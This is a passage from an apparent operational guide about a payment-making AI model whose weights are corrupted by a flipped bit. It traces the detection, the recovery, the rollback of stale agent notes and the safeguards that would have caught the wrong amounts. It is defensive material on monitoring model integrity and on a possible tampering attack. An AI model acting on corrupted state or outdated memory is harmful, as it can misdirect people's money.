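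The conversation is another kind of memory. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that statements in an agent's text can become outdated when a system restores an earlier state. For example, "The invoice is paid" may no longer be true. It is safer to start a new conversation with a current list of payments from the bank.

### A wrong amount, eight minutes after the last good check

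Suppose the assistant's weights pass their check at 10:00, and the next check is due at 10:10. The assistant makes a call every ten seconds and needs five calls per bill, so it writes a payment order every 50 seconds. Each order waits in a queue for five minutes. The operator caps single payments at 1,000 euros because the assistant also pays the rent.

At 10:08, a program that compares completed payments with invoices reports that City Energy has received 842 euros instead of 84.20. Since the last good check, the assistant has made 48 calls and written nine orders. Three have gone to the bank, and six are still queued.

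The operator freezes the queue and disables the payment credentials. The bank has not confirmed the third order, sent at 10:07:30, and a lookup by request number finds nothing. The operator waits instead of resending it, and at 10:11 the bank lists it as executed.

Meanwhile, the operator saves the logs and the weights. A fingerprint check shows that one table of weights has changed since loading. A second server loads a verified copy of the model and replays the nine orders from the recorded inputs, and seven come out the same. In the other two, the verified copy writes 84.20 euros for City Energy and 31.50 euros for a water bill still in the queue, for which the damaged model had written 315. The invoices confirm both of the verified copy's figures and contain no hidden instructions.

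The fault is therefore in the weights, and the operator finds a single flipped bit by comparing them with the clean table. Either chance or an attacker could have flipped it, so the operator checks who had access to the machine and keeps the GPU out of service for testing.

The operator asks City Energy to return 757.80 euros. The healthy assistant must not pay the 84.20 euros as well, and the used request number prevents this. The assistant writes a new order for the water bill, which can keep the old request number because the bank never received the first order. The other five queued orders are correct and go out.

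The assistant has also written three notes since 10:00, one of which gives 842 euros as City Energy's usual monthly charge. The operator discards all three by restoring the 10:00 version of the notes, then starts the assistant on the second server with a new conversation and a current list of payments.

Comparing each order with its invoice before release would have stopped both wrong payments. Holding each order until the next successful check of the model's weights would have kept all nine orders in the queue, because the 10:10 check would have failed. The average wait would still have been about five minutes.
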